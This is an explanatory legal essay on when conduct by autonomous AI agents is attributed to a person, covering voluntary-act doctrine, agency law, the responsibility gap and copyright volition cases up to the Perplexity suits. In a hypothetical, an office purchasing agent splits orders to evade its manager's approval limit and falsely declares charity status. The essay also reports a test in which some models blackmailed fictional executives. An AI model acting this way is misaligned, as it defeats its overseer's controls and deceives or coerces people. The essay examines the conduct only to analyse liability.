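# When an autonomous AI system's conduct counts as its own act

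## What the law counts as an act, and whose act it is

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps with software tools to complete a task. Companies and private users now give agents email accounts, payment cards and passwords, and the agents place orders, send messages and change records without a person approving each step. When one of those steps breaks a rule or harms someone, a court may have to decide whose act it was. Judges decided similar questions long before the current generation of AI, in disputes over machines that copied films, traded currencies or sent official letters, and they have almost always attributed the act to a person or a company.

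Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency* that AI systems are property under current law. They hold no rights and owe no duties, so they cannot be sued or held liable. The legal idea of an act also developed around human bodies and is narrower than the everyday one.

### A reflex and a blow

In American criminal law the standard starting point is the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that many states have drawn on. Under section 2.01, a person is guilty of an offence only if liability rests on conduct that includes a voluntary act, or on a failure to do something the person was physically able to do. The drafters explained "voluntary" mainly by listing what falls outside it: reflexes, convulsions, movements during sleep or unconsciousness, conduct under hypnosis, and any other movement that "is not a product of the effort or determination of the actor".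 If a doctor taps a patient's knee and the leg jerks up and hits a nurse, the movement is a reflex and the patient has committed no crime. If the patient punches the nurse in anger, the blow is a voluntary act, and a prosecutor can go on to ask what he intended. Few criminal statutes spell out the requirement, but modern courts usually read it into them, according to the treatise chapter *§ 9.02 Voluntary Act*.

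Tort law, which lets the victims of civil wrongs claim compensation, makes nearly the same distinction. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, defines an act in section 2 as "an external manifestation of the actor's will". A comment adds that a muscular reaction is always an act unless it is purely reflexive. Under the Code even a reflex is an "act", though an involuntary one, but this small difference in vocabulary doesn't change the result for the knee or the punch.

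The Restatement definition also leaves out the results of an act, however direct or intended. Pulling a trigger is an act, and the death that follows is a result. Similarly, a user's typing of an instruction to an AI system is an act, and everything the system does afterwards looks like a result. The later disputes are largely about whether that description is fair when the system runs for three days and makes hundreds of choices.

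### Four questions in one

When we say that somebody "did" something, we usually answer several questions at once: whether there was an act in the technical sense, whether it caused the harm, what the person intended or knew, and whose act the courts treat it as. People arguing about AI often shift from one question to another, so it helps to look at cases where answering one does not settle the others.

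In 1976 Norman Russ, a Connecticut man with severe paranoid schizophrenia, beat his father-in-law with a beer bottle, fetched a rifle from another room and shot him dead. A criminal court found him not guilty by reason of insanity. The widow then sued for damages, and Russ argued that behaviour arising from uncontrollable delusions was not an act. In *Polmatier v. Russ*, Justice Glass (1988) rejected this argument. He held that Russ had acted, because nothing suggested a reflex or a convulsion and a psychiatrist had testified that Russ, though unable to choose rationally, could make a "schizophrenic or crazy choice". Glass dealt with intention separately. In tort, a person intends a consequence if he desires it or believes it substantially certain to follow, even if his reasons are irrational. The killing was therefore an intentional tort, although Russ lacked the intent that criminal responsibility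 requires.

Causing a harm is also different from being to blame for it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, describes a careful scientist who gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and drops a tube of toxin that kills her colleagues. She caused the deaths, but she is not to blame for them as she would be if she had dropped the tube on purpose. Lawyers also distinguish proximate causes from other causes. A proximate cause is close enough to the harm, and connected to it in the right way, for whoever brought it about to answer for the harm.

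The Model Penal Code has four grades of mental state. A person acts with purpose when the result is his conscious object, and with knowledge when he is aware that the result is practically certain. He acts recklessly when he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently when he fails to notice such a risk but should have.

Attribution is the legal step that treats an event produced by a machine or a subordinate as a particular person's act. The law professor Deborah DeMott describes a dispute in which only attribution was in doubt in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*. Albert Arillotta, writing from an email address at the company Recovery Express, arranged to buy scrap railcars from CSX Transportation. He took the railcars apart and hauled them away, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. CSX needed the court to treat the purchase as Recovery Express's. The court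 refused because an email address does not show that its holder may sign contracts for the company, and the judge remarked that otherwise even the night watchman could bind it.

### Why a program is not an agent in the legal sense

The rules that decided the railcar case belong to agency law, where the term "AI agent" causes confusion. Engineers use "agent" for software that acts with some independence, while lawyers use it for one party to a legal relationship. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines that relationship as one in which a principal agrees that an agent shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees to do so. Both must be persons, which Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* means that they can hold legal rights and owe legal duties. A corporation is a person in this sense,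 but a dog or a computer program is not. The Restatement's commentary places computer programs among the "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

DeMott compares such a program to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. In practice, this comparison makes the user more answerable. An employer can sometimes escape liability for an employee who goes on a "frolic", the legal term for doing something for his own ends outside the job. DeMott denies that a malfunctioning program is like that employee, even if neither its designer nor its user anticipated the malfunction. On her reasoning, if Recovery Express's own purchasing software had ordered the railcars, the company could not have disowned the order as the software's frolic.

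Legislators took the same view early. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that most American states have adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means "used independently to initiate an action" or to respond to records without an individual's review. But the official commentary calls such an agent a tool of the person who uses it.

The instrument view has two weaknesses. The first is that its sources are qualified. The Restatement limits its statement about programs with the words "at present", and the commentary to the Uniform Act refers to software that operates within the limits of its programming. Powell argues that the Restatement appears to have had only simple automated programs in view, and that systems able to cope with unanticipated events should count as persons in agency law. Lawmakers have shown little interest in that, and Idaho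 and Utah have passed statutes that rule out personhood for AI. The second weakness is that an instrument needs a user. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that earns enough to pay its own server costs and keeps running for years after its owner dies. The paper suggests borrowing from maritime law, under which a claimant can have a ship itself arrested and sold when its owner is out of reach. An ordinary business tool does have an identifiable user, though, and the instrument view faces a different problem there.

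### What an autonomous system adds

The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, defines autonomy as the ability to complete objectives with limited or no human input, control or oversight. Its *AI and the Law* (2025) gives the example of an AI agent that is told to book a holiday, breaks the task into steps and carries them out. Autonomy covers three kinds of behaviour, each of which challenges a different part of the older reasoning, and a hypothetical office purchasing agent shows all three. Suppose a manager connects the agent to the company's email, several suppliers' websites and a payment card. She tells it to keep the office stocked and to ask her before placing any order above $500.

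The system might start a task unasked. For example, it might process an email saying that five people will join next month and begin an order for five chairs, though nobody mentioned chairs. Older software could also place orders by itself, but typically because someone had written a rule that set the trigger, such as "buy paper when fewer than ten boxes remain". In the chair example, the last human act is a general instruction from weeks before.

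The system might take a series of steps that no one specified. To get the chairs, it compares sellers, opens a trade account and accepts the seller's terms, which include a minimum spend over twelve months. Each step is routine, but together they bind the company to a contract no one there has read. Artzt and deVadoss write in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that a single step in a business workflow may look minor while the whole series affects someone's job, credit or legal position. Some of the steps can also be carried out by other software. Mukherjee and Chang describe a system that is asked for a report on market trends and launches subordinate agents that copy protected material on a large scale.

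Or the system might choose its own means of pursuing the goal. The chairs cost $240 each, $1,200 in all, which is over the manager's limit. The system places three separate orders of $480, $480 and $240, so that none needs approval. It also ticks a box declaring the company a registered charity, because charities get a discount. The manager set the goal, but the system's means defeated her one safeguard and included a false statement to the seller. The Law Commission describes similar conduct in a test of 16 advanced models in a simulated business, where some of them blackmailed fictional executives despite express directions not to.

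No human being made the false declaration, so the nearest voluntary act is the manager's instruction or the company's decision to install the system. Without either, the seller would have lost nothing, but a defendant could argue that an output nobody predicted broke the chain of causation between the instruction and the loss. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* lists this argument among the difficulties the Commission foresees. Nobody at the company meant to deceive anyone. Some scholars would look for a "functional intention" in the system's own behaviour, but that is a proposal, not current law. Attribution is easy on the instrument view, since the declaration came from the company's tool. By contrast, Arillotta's conduct was plain, but its attribution to the company failed.

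Some fields of law combine these questions. American copyright law, for instance, requires "volitional conduct", meaning conduct closely enough connected to making a copy that a court will treat the person as having made it.

### Matthias's gap, and the people who chose to deploy

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) is the best-known statement of the idea that perhaps nobody should answer for a harmful step that nobody chose or could have predicted. Matthias argued that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through a manual that sets out what the machine will do. An operator who uses the machine as specified accepts responsibility for the consequences. If the machine departs from the specification,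 the manufacturer is responsible.

Matthias then imagined a Mars rover that stores images of the ground it has crossed and uses them to pick its route. It falls into a hole. The operator sent no command that put it there. The programmer wrote a sound algorithm, and the rover was working from data it had gathered after landing. Matthias argued that as engineers move from writing every line of a program to building systems that learn in use, they gradually hand control to the machine and its surroundings, until no one has enough control to be fairly held responsible. He thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, and concluded that society faces a "responsibility gap".

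Matthias's examples depend on machines that keep learning while they work. Many current AI agents do not retrain themselves as they work, but much of his argument still applies to them because what they do next depends on the emails, web pages and other systems' outputs they take in. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies it to them on the ground that users, developers (who build the system), deployers (who use it in their own business) and third parties all lack complete control. That premise is too weak to support the conclusion, since courts regularly hold drivers liable even though no driver has complete control of a car. Matthias needs the claim that nobody has *enough* control, which his critics dispute.

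The main reply is that people chose to deploy the system. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues this with the example of a driver who knows he has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He had no control at the moment of the collision, but he is responsible because he knew the risk, weighed it and got into the car. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon is in the same position, unable to predict which mistake the weapon will make but aware, or obliged to be aware, of what kinds of mistake are possible.

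New York judges had reached a similar result in criminal law decades earlier. Quimbee's case summary, *People v. Decina*, describes a defendant who had an epileptic attack while driving, and whose car jumped a kerb and killed four people. Although a convulsion is not a voluntary act, the Appellate Division held in *People v. Decina* (1956) that it is enough if a driver knows he has a condition that will deprive him of control, can foresee that this is likely to happen, and drives anyway. The Model Penal Code allows for this because it requires conduct that *includes* a voluntary act, which may come well before the harm. By the same logic, switching on an AI agent could be the voluntary act behind something it does days later.

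Defenders of the reply concede that a gap may remain where the consequences were unforeseeable. The kinds of accident a self-driving car could have are fairly easy to list, but it is harder to list what could go wrong with a general-purpose system that has a payment card and internet access. The manager who worried about overspending may never have thought of false charity declarations. However, what is foreseeable depends on what people know. Each published test or incident makes it harder for the next deployer to claim surprise, so this part of the gap should shrink over time.

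Intention is a harder problem. Someone who deploys a system despite a known risk may be reckless or negligent without intending the harm, which would require having it as a purpose or knowing that it was practically certain. If a wrong requires an intent to deceive, the manager did not have it, and her decision to deploy the system is not a substitute. Wrongs that require intention are therefore the most likely to create an accountability gap, in which a system causes harm and no person meets the legal test for answering for it. The Law Commission calls these "liability gaps", as quoted in Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025).

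Compensation is easier, because civil courts have never confined it to people who were in control. In *Polmatier*, Glass drew on an 1887 Illinois decision in which the judges admitted that it was hard to make an insane person pay for what he could not avoid. They still made his estate pay, partly to give relatives with an interest in the money a reason to keep him from hurting people. An AI agent has no estate, but the point about incentives applies to whoever runs or builds it. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on non-deliberate harms from AI. The taskforce concluded that English private law can generally deal with these harms without a new liability regime, the law firm Freshfields reports. A developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input, according to Pinsent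 Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. DeMott's typewriter comparison suggests that the user is responsible. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

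## Copyright and the person who presses the button

Copyright infringement is a strict liability offense in American law, so someone who copies a protected work without permission is liable even if he didn't intend to infringe or know that anyone owned the work. A court dealing with an automated copy therefore mostly has to decide whose act the copying was. Judges have considered this question since 1995, in disputes over bulletin boards, video recorders and music websites. Most of them require "volitional conduct" for direct infringement, but they disagree about what the phrase means.

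Who made the copy matters because a copyright owner has to prove more against anyone who did not make it himself. The two main forms of secondary liability in copyright are contributory and vicarious infringement. Contributory infringement requires that the defendant knew of the infringing activity and induced, caused or materially contributed to it. Vicarious infringement requires that he had the right and ability to supervise the activity and a direct financial interest in it.

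### Usenet and the copying machine

Dennis Erlich was a Scientology minister who became a critic of the church. He posted passages from the works of its founder, L. Ron Hubbard, to a discussion group on Usenet, a worldwide network of computers that pass messages to one another. He connected to Usenet by dialling into a bulletin board that Thomas Klemesrud ran from his home for about 500 paying users. Klemesrud's computer stored each message, and software then copied it to the computers of Netcom, a large internet provider, and to the rest of Usenet within hours. Netcom's copy stayed up for eleven days and Klemesrud's for three. The copyright holders sued Erlich, Klemesrud and Netcom.

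Judge Whyte (1995), in *Religious Tech. Center v. Netcom On-Line Comm*, accepted that Netcom's computers had made copies. An appeals court had already held, in *MAI v. Peak*, that a repairman makes a copy when he switches on a customer's computer and the operating system loads into its memory. But the repairman had started that process himself, whereas Netcom had only installed software that forwarded everything it received. Whyte compared the company to the owner of a copying machine who lets the public use it. He wrote that even under strict liability there should be "some element of volition or causation", and he found none where a third party had used the defendant's system to make the copy. Otherwise, he reasoned, every Usenet server in the world would have infringed. The copyright holders had warned Netcom about Erlich, the user who posted their works, and the company had done nothing.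 Whyte thought the warning could not settle who had made a copy, but it could matter to contributory infringement, so he let that claim continue.

In *Volition and Copyright Infringement*, Denicola (2016) writes that the Netcom court was the first to use the word "volition" in copyright law, and he thinks it was a poor choice. Tort lawyers use the word to exclude involuntary movements such as reflexes. Netcom's managers chose to install the system and run it, so their conduct was entirely voluntary in the ordinary sense.

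Nine years later a federal appeals court applied Whyte's reasoning to a company whose staff looked at the material before it went online. LoopNet ran a website where brokers advertised commercial property. A broker uploading a photograph had to promise that he had the right to use it. A LoopNet employee then glanced at the photograph to check that it showed commercial property and carried no obvious sign of someone else's copyright, and clicked an "accept" button to post it. By September 2001 CoStar, a property data company, had found more than 300 of its photographs among the roughly 33,000 on the site.

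In *CoStar Group v. LoopNet, Inc*, Judge Niemeyer (2004) held that LoopNet was not directly liable. He wrote that owning a machine that other people use to make illegal copies is not enough, and that the owner's own conduct must have "a nexus sufficiently close and causal to the illegal copying". The employee's quick look did not supply that connection because, according to a summary by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the court did not regard this kind of gatekeeping as real control over content. One of the three judges dissented, and the copyright blog Copyhype quotes his complaint that the majority had gone well beyond *Netcom* and given online infringers more protection than they would get in print.

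The same court set a limit in 2009 in *Quantum v. Sprint*, where computers automatically loaded a copy of the plaintiff's software into memory whenever they started up. Sprint argued that automatic copying could not be volitional. It lost because its own employees, not outside customers, had set off the copying.

### The video recorder in another building

Cablevision, a cable company, planned a service that would store recordings of programmes on hard drives at its own premises instead of on a recorder in the customer's home. A customer would choose a programme with her remote control, Cablevision's equipment would record it, and she would play it back through her television. Film and television companies sued before the service started. They had given up any claim of contributory infringement, as Filewrapper's *Second Circuit* (2008) explains, so the case depended on whether the company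 or the customer made the recordings.

In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that the customer, not Cablevision, made the copies. It reasoned that with an ordinary video recorder, "the person who actually presses the button" supplies the volition, not whoever builds, maintains or owns the machine. The court saw no reason to treat a recorder in another building differently. It distinguished asking a human employee, who then makes the copy volitionally, from giving a command to a system that carries it out automatically. This explained why copy shops had lost earlier cases in which their staff photocopied course readings for students. The court acknowledged that Cablevision, by choosing which channels customers could record from, was more closely involved in the copying than a copy shop's owner, but not closely enough to be treated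 as making the copies in the customer's place.

Aereo, which streamed broadcast television over the internet, took the same logic further. When a subscriber picked a programme on its website, the system assigned her a tiny antenna, recorded the broadcast in a folder reserved for her and streamed that recording to her alone. The broadcasters claimed that Aereo was infringing another of their exclusive rights under copyright by performing their programmes to the public. In 2014 six Supreme Court justices agreed. Their opinion did not mention volition and relied on Aereo's "overwhelming likeness" to the cable companies that the statute plainly covers.

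Justice Scalia, writing for the three dissenters, centred his opinion on the volition rule. Aereo's system relayed nothing until a subscriber chose a programme, so in his view the subscriber performed it. He likened the service to "a copy shop that provides its patrons with a library card". Scalia thought Aereo might still be liable. He saw the rule as a way of sorting claims, so that plaintiffs would pursue companies like Aereo for secondary liability, which was not before the Court.

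His dissent has had more influence on this point than the majority opinion. Copyhype notes that several appeals courts later rejected the argument that *Aereo* had abolished the requirement, reasoning that the majority's silence left it in place.

### Album covers that no user requested

The case closest to the conduct of an AI agent involves album cover pictures. Michael Robertson founded MP3tunes in 2005. Its customers could upload their music to an online "locker" and play it on other devices. In October 2006 the company added a feature to LockerSync, its uploading software. If a customer uploaded a song file with no cover picture, the software looked for the picture on Amazon's website and downloaded it to MP3tunes's servers. MP3tunes had agreements with Amazon, but an Amazon analyst testified that this copying broke them.

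Record companies and music publishers sued mainly over pirated songs, and a jury awarded them about $48 million in all. For the claims about cover art, the trial judge told the jurors that a direct infringer "must have engaged in a volitional act that causes the alleged copying". They found MP3tunes directly liable for 296 pictures, though the judge later set aside part of that finding. Robertson appealed against the rest, arguing that the customer had directed each download by choosing a song. This was a fair application of *Cartoon Network*, because no one at MP3tunes touched anything when a picture was copied, and no picture would have been copied if the customer had not pressed a button.

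In *EMI Christian Music Grp., Inc. et al. v. MP3tunes, LLC et al* (2016), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that a jury could find that "copying of the cover art was directed by MP3tunes, not users". MP3tunes's employees had testified that they designed the software to fetch the copyrighted cover art whenever a customer uploaded a copyrighted song. The customer had not asked for the cover art and often did not know that it was protected. For the same reason, the company lost a statutory defence that protects websites only when they store material at a user's direction.

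The court compared what the customer had asked for with what the system copied, and it held the operator responsible for the difference. That difference could be large when an AI agent takes steps nobody ordered. But the programmers at MP3tunes wrote the instruction to fetch covers, and the software did exactly what they intended, so the court did not have to consider a system that found a protected work without such an instruction.

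### Disagreement over the word

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, tried to settle the meaning of volition in *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017), a case about another Usenet provider. It said the word means proximate cause, not an act of willing or choosing. Two years later, in *VHT v. Zillow*, a dispute over photographs on a property website, the court called the distinction between active and passive participation central. That distinction is easier to apply to a website that only stores files than to one whose software does things by itself.

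The judges in New York disagreed with one another in *BWP Media v. Polyvore* (2019), a case about celebrity photographs that users had posted on a website. Their short joint opinion sent the case back to the trial court because, according to the law firm Robins Kaplan, the parties disputed whether the site had made extra copies that its users never requested. Each of the three judges then wrote separately. Judge Walker, who had also written the *Cartoon Network* opinion, wrote that volition and causation are different things, and he did not want to bring the "confusing baggage" of proximate cause into copyright. Judge Newman replied that judges who write about volition are really describing causation and should call it that. Judge Pooler thought the answer would depend on whether the website was sufficiently tied to the act of copying.

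In 2022 the same court took the narrowest view so far, in *ABKCO v. Sagan*. William Sagan had bought a collection of concert recordings from the 1960s and 1970s, many of them bootlegs, and offered them for download through a company he controlled. Clarida's (2024) lecture on the case, *Looking for "The Person Who Actually Presses the Button"*, says that Sagan went ahead despite knowing about the licensing problem. He personally chose which concerts to put online and told his chief technology officer to digitise and post them. The judges left the damages of $189,500 in place but reversed the finding that Sagan himself was a direct infringer. They wrote that he had given instructions and made plans, but that there was no evidence he had pressed the button. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2023.

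An appeals court in Boston had reached nearly the opposite result ten years earlier. Archbishop Gregory had told a colleague, Father Peter, to post a monastery's copyrighted texts on his website. The court held the archbishop directly liable but declined to decide whether the law requires volition.

### White v. DistroKid

Both lines of New York cases, one about systems that follow a user's instructions and one about systems that copy unasked, came up in a dispute over the album *Here I Am*. Brian White makes "beats", the instrumental tracks that other musicians sing over. He orally licensed some of them to Eunice Rivers in return for half the proceeds and her promise to keep booking live shows for him, and she used them to make the album. White says that she then stopped booking and paying him, so in December 2021 he withdrew his permission and removed the album from DistroKid, a service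 that sends musicians' recordings to Spotify, iTunes and other online shops. Rivers uploaded it again from her own account.

White sued DistroKid for direct infringement, alleging that it had done more than receive the upload: it had also made further copies, converted at least one of them to another format, and distributed the album to the shops. In *White v. DistroKid*, Magistrate Judge Gorenstein (2025) compared *Cartoon Network* with *MP3tunes* and found DistroKid more like Cablevision, the defendant in *Cartoon Network*. Rivers had ordered the distribution, and nothing in White's complaint suggested that any other person was involved in the copying, converting or sending. The three steps were parts of an automatic process, and listing them separately did not make any of them volitional conduct.

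White replied that, under *Polyvore*, DistroKid was responsible for the extra copies because Rivers had uploaded one copy and had not asked for the others. Gorenstein answered that *Polyvore* did not treat every unrequested copy as volitional. The extra copies in that case had appeared on the public website, which arguably tied the company more closely to the infringement. He also rejected the argument that DistroKid had chosen the shops. DistroKid had decided which shops to offer, as Cablevision had decided which channels to offer, but Rivers picked from the list.

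The decision has practical merit. *"Volitional Conduct" Doctrine Helps DistroKid Defeat Copyright Infringement Claim*, on Eric Goldman's blog, asks how the company could have known who was right when the licence was oral and undocumented. Because liability is strict, honest confusion would not have been a defence, but the volition requirement let DistroKid defeat the claim quickly.

I would not, however, put much weight on the absence of human staff or read the case as a rule that automation protects a company, because no human fetched the covers at MP3tunes either. A better way to reconcile the two decisions is to compare the works copied. DistroKid's extra copies were of the album Rivers had supplied, and it needed them to carry out her order, whereas MP3tunes fetched a different work from somewhere else.

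Companies that sell the recordings themselves may have a harder time than DistroKid, which won on the written claims alone. The heirs of several songwriters, including Harold Arlen, sued Apple over recordings that third-party distributors had allegedly pirated and sold through the iTunes Store. Loeb & Loeb's *SA Music LLC v. Apple Inc* (2022) reports that the judge left the question of Apple's volition to a jury but thought no reasonable jury could find that Apple had infringed wilfully.

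### What volition could mean for an AI agent

Mukherjee and Chang's market report example is a useful test of these ideas. A user types a request for a report and presses enter, and the system's subordinate agents copy protected material to produce it. The user is the last human to press a button, but he ordered only a report and may not know that the copies exist, whereas the customer in *Cartoon Network* had ordered a recording of a specific programme. If a court looks instead for the source of the immediate command to copy, that source is another piece of software.

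*Sagan* makes the button test look even stranger. Sagan did not press the button, because he told a person which concerts to post. If he had typed the same list into an AI agent, a court following *Cartoon Network* would probably say that he had pressed it, because he had given a command to a system, even though his own behaviour would have been the same. The test also fits some older cases badly. As Clarida points out, a LoopNet employee did click a button, and LoopNet still won. Denicola adds the example of a website that offers pirated songs. Its visitors click "download", but few people would say that this clears the site's owner. The test also looks for a single person at the button, yet Denicola notes that the Supreme Court saw no difficulty in 1931 with holding two parties liable for the same music: a radio station that broadcast it without a licence and a hotel that relayed the broadcast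 to its guests.

Clarida would decide liability by proximate cause rather than by who pressed the button. Even where liability is strict, he argues, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant caused the harm, and courts in tort cases have had about 150 years to work out how. More than one person may be legally responsible for the same harm. In a 1994 New York case, a passenger who had urged a driver to follow another car could be liable for the fatal chase that followed. Clarida thinks Sagan was at least jointly responsible in the same way.

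He explains *Cartoon Network* by the doctrine of intervening cause, under which a later, independent act can break the link between an earlier act and the harm. His example is a 1908 Arkansas case in which a mining company left blasting caps where children walked to school, and a boy named Charlie Copple took some home. His mother thought they were spent and let him play with them for a week. He then took them to school, where one of his friends was badly hurt. The court held that the parents' conduct had broken the link, so the company did not have to pay. In his account, Cablevision's customers also broke the link by deciding for themselves what to record, while Sagan's brother-in-law did not because he was following orders.

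This works fairly well for the market report. The user never independently decided to copy anything, so his request should not break the causal chain back to the company running the agent. The agent's choice of method should not break it either, because New York's standard jury instruction on intervening causes refers to the act of a third person, and an AI agent is not legally a person. The remaining questions are whether the copying was foreseeable, and to whom.

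There are two objections to proximate cause. Denicola thinks it is the wrong concept, because tort law normally uses it to connect a wrong to the plaintiff's injury, whereas the courts here want to know whether the defendant committed the wrong. The second objection is that it is vague. Clarida himself quotes a scholar of the 1920s who called it the joker in a game of poker, because judges can make it stand for whatever they need. He accepts this vagueness in order to avoid bad rules. He also cites survey research about a scenario in which a professor and an administrator each take a pen from a bowl, leaving none for an important telephone message. Only the administrator was allowed to take one, and most people blamed the professor. If judges think the same way, they will tend to treat whoever broke a rule as the "cause". That may be no help when the user and the company both behaved normally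 and only the agent did something forbidden.

A third possibility is to ask whether somebody built the system to produce the forbidden result. Denicola cites an article in which Nicole Bashor imagines a search engine company that programs a robot to download music illegally. Bashor writes that the company surely does not escape liability just because a robot did the downloading. *MP3tunes* is close to this. But design alone can't be decisive, since the *Cartoon Network* judges described Cablevision's recorder as a system that exists only to produce copies and still ruled for Cablevision. This test would also miss most cases in which an agent chose its own means, because a developer who builds a general-purpose agent usually has no plan for it to copy anyone's market research.

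I think Denicola's own proposal is the most useful one for agents. He would hold the owner of a system directly liable only if the owner has a connection to the particular work that was copied. In practice, he argues, courts find no volition when the owner could have prevented the infringement only by policing its customers. Choosing the work is often good evidence of a connection, but it is not essential. A copy shop is liable for unlicensed copies of readings that professors choose, and Netflix would be liable for showing unlicensed works that its subscribers choose. Netflix can avoid infringing by checking the licences for its own catalogue, whereas DistroKid could have avoided it only by investigating Rivers.

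An agent that picks its own sources is in some ways easier to control than a crowd of customers. The company that runs it can block websites or restrict what the agent downloads, without watching what any user does. The best precedent may be the web crawler, the program a search engine uses to collect pages and images. No employee decides which pictures a crawler copies, but Denicola reports that courts have treated the copying as the search engine company's own act. They have excused it only when they found it to be fair use, the defence that permits some unlicensed copying. But a crawler does the same thing everywhere for its owner, while an agent carries out a user's request. If the user gives it a protected file and tells it to make ten copies, the user is in the same position as someone operating a copying machine.

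In *A Deep Look at Copyright's Volitional Conduct Doctrine and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Goranin (2025) defends the volitional conduct doctrine as a useful companion to fair use and secondary liability. He traces its rationale to the harsh rule in the repairman's case, which made every temporary copy in a computer's memory a possible infringement, and treats the doctrine's later development as a form of proximate cause. He then examines how well the copy-shop comparisons fit generative AI, considers how a developer's precautions against infringement might count, and proposes a jury instruction for generative AI cases. Goranin does not expect the doctrine to decide cases by itself, but thinks it can help judges and juries frame the issue.

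A good jury instruction would improve on the one in *MP3tunes*, which required a volitional act that caused the copying and so repeated the two words that Walker and Newman could not agree on. Giving weight to precautions would also encourage developers to take them, although it fits a little awkwardly with strict liability, under which care is normally no excuse. Leaving the matter to juries also has a drawback, since a company like DistroKid could no longer end a case early and might have to settle weak claims.

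Defenders of the doctrine have usually relied on secondary liability to reach those who escape direct liability. Copyhype argued in June 2026 that secondary liability has been a weaker backstop since the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox v. Sony*, and that courts should therefore reconsider direct liability as well. Autonomous agents raise a more basic problem. As Whyte mentioned in passing in 1995, nobody can be a contributory infringer unless somebody else is a direct one. If a court decides that the user did not make the copies because he never asked for them, and that the company did not make them because it pressed no button, there is no direct infringer and the contributory claim fails too.

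Clarida worries about this, and expects defendants to argue that the AI pressed the button. Mala Chatterjee and Jeanne Fromer have suggested that a machine might have volition in a functional sense, but Clarida would rather avoid that question. He says courts never asked whether dynamite or a wild animal had volition, but made the person who kept the animal, or chose to work with the dynamite, pay for the damage. That approach would close the gap in principle. But while a wild animal generally has one keeper, an AI agent may have a developer, a deployer and a user, and Clarida does not say which of them should pay.

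## Who makes the copy when a chatbot answers

Perplexity AI runs a chatbot that searches the web and writes answers to users' questions. In several New York lawsuits, it argues that if an answer contains an unlawful copy, the user made it, not the company. The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune brought two of these suits in December 2025. The newspapers accuse Perplexity of taking their paywalled articles and repeating them, sometimes word for word, to its paying customers.

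Most AI companies facing such claims have relied on fair use. Perplexity relies first on *Cartoon Network*, which treated a cable company's customers as the makers of recordings on its remote video recorder. That decision binds trial judges in New York. But the lawyer Garhart (2026) wrote in *Is Perplexity’s ‘no volition’ copyright strategy a clever legal shield* that no court had yet considered the theory for a generative AI search engine.

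### Between the question and the answer

Perplexity calls its product an "answer engine". It connects a search system to a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate more text. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. Perplexity's *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant’s Motions to Dismiss* (2026) repeats the newspapers' four-step description of it. The software receives a question, retrieves related material, adds that material to the question, and passes both to the model, which writes a reply in ordinary prose. Someone who asks how many bedrooms the White House has gets an answer with links to the sources and doesn't need to open any of them.

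In a similar case, publishers sued Cohere, another AI company, over a product that can run with retrieval on or off. With retrieval on, the product returned verbatim copies and long excerpts of their articles, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025). With it off, the product often answered a request for a specific article with an invented one under the publisher's name. The protected text therefore came from a retrieval step that the company had built and that ran after the user had finished typing.

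The newspapers make separate claims about what goes into Perplexity's system and what comes out. The first is that Perplexity copied their articles with its crawlers and drew on other companies' databases of scraped pages to fill its search index. Perplexity disputes this claim but has not asked the judge to dismiss it, and accepts that it concerns Perplexity's own alleged volitional acts. The second is that the answers themselves infringe, and only this claim raises the question of whether the user or the company acted.

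### "The user presses the button"

In April 2026 Perplexity asked Judge Loretta Preska to dismiss the claim about answers. A judge deciding such a motion assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong. Perplexity argued that they would not, because the newspapers had not identified anything a person other than the user did between the prompt and the answer. It said that "the user presses the button" and the answer engine runs automatically.

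Perplexity thinks its position is stronger than Cablevision's because Cablevision's system existed to make copies, whereas Perplexity offers a general research tool that people can use without copying anything. It says *MP3tunes* is different because no customer in that case had asked for the album covers.

Perplexity also says the newspapers or their lawyers probably wrote the prompts in the complaints, and calls this "highly atypical, litigation-driven" behaviour the proximate cause of any copying. The prompts include requests to "provide the contents" of a named article, to give its first five paragraphs, and to supply exact passages. Several went through Sonar, an interface that lets other software use Perplexity's system. Perplexity adds that the newspapers give specific examples for only eleven works with registered copyrights, six from the Tribune and five from the Times, out of the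 millions they say it infringed.

The comparison with Cablevision works best when a person asks a chatbot for the contents of a named article. That person has picked the work and asked for a copy, much as Cablevision's customer picked a programme and pressed record.

The point about atypical use is weaker. The complaints can't establish how often ordinary readers receive long passages. Perplexity's records might. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times v. Perplexity AI* reports that the two sides have disagreed about which records they must preserve. A rare use can also be foreseeable. A company that invites the public to ask about news articles can expect somebody to ask for the first five paragraphs, and it can program its software to refuse.

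### The newspapers' reply

The newspapers replied in May 2026 that "Perplexity itself scraped, crawled, copied, and curated" their content for use in its answers, according to MLex's *Chicago Tribune, New York Times defend copyright claims against Perplexity AI* (2026). They argue that the company cannot blame users for the output of a system it built with copied news.

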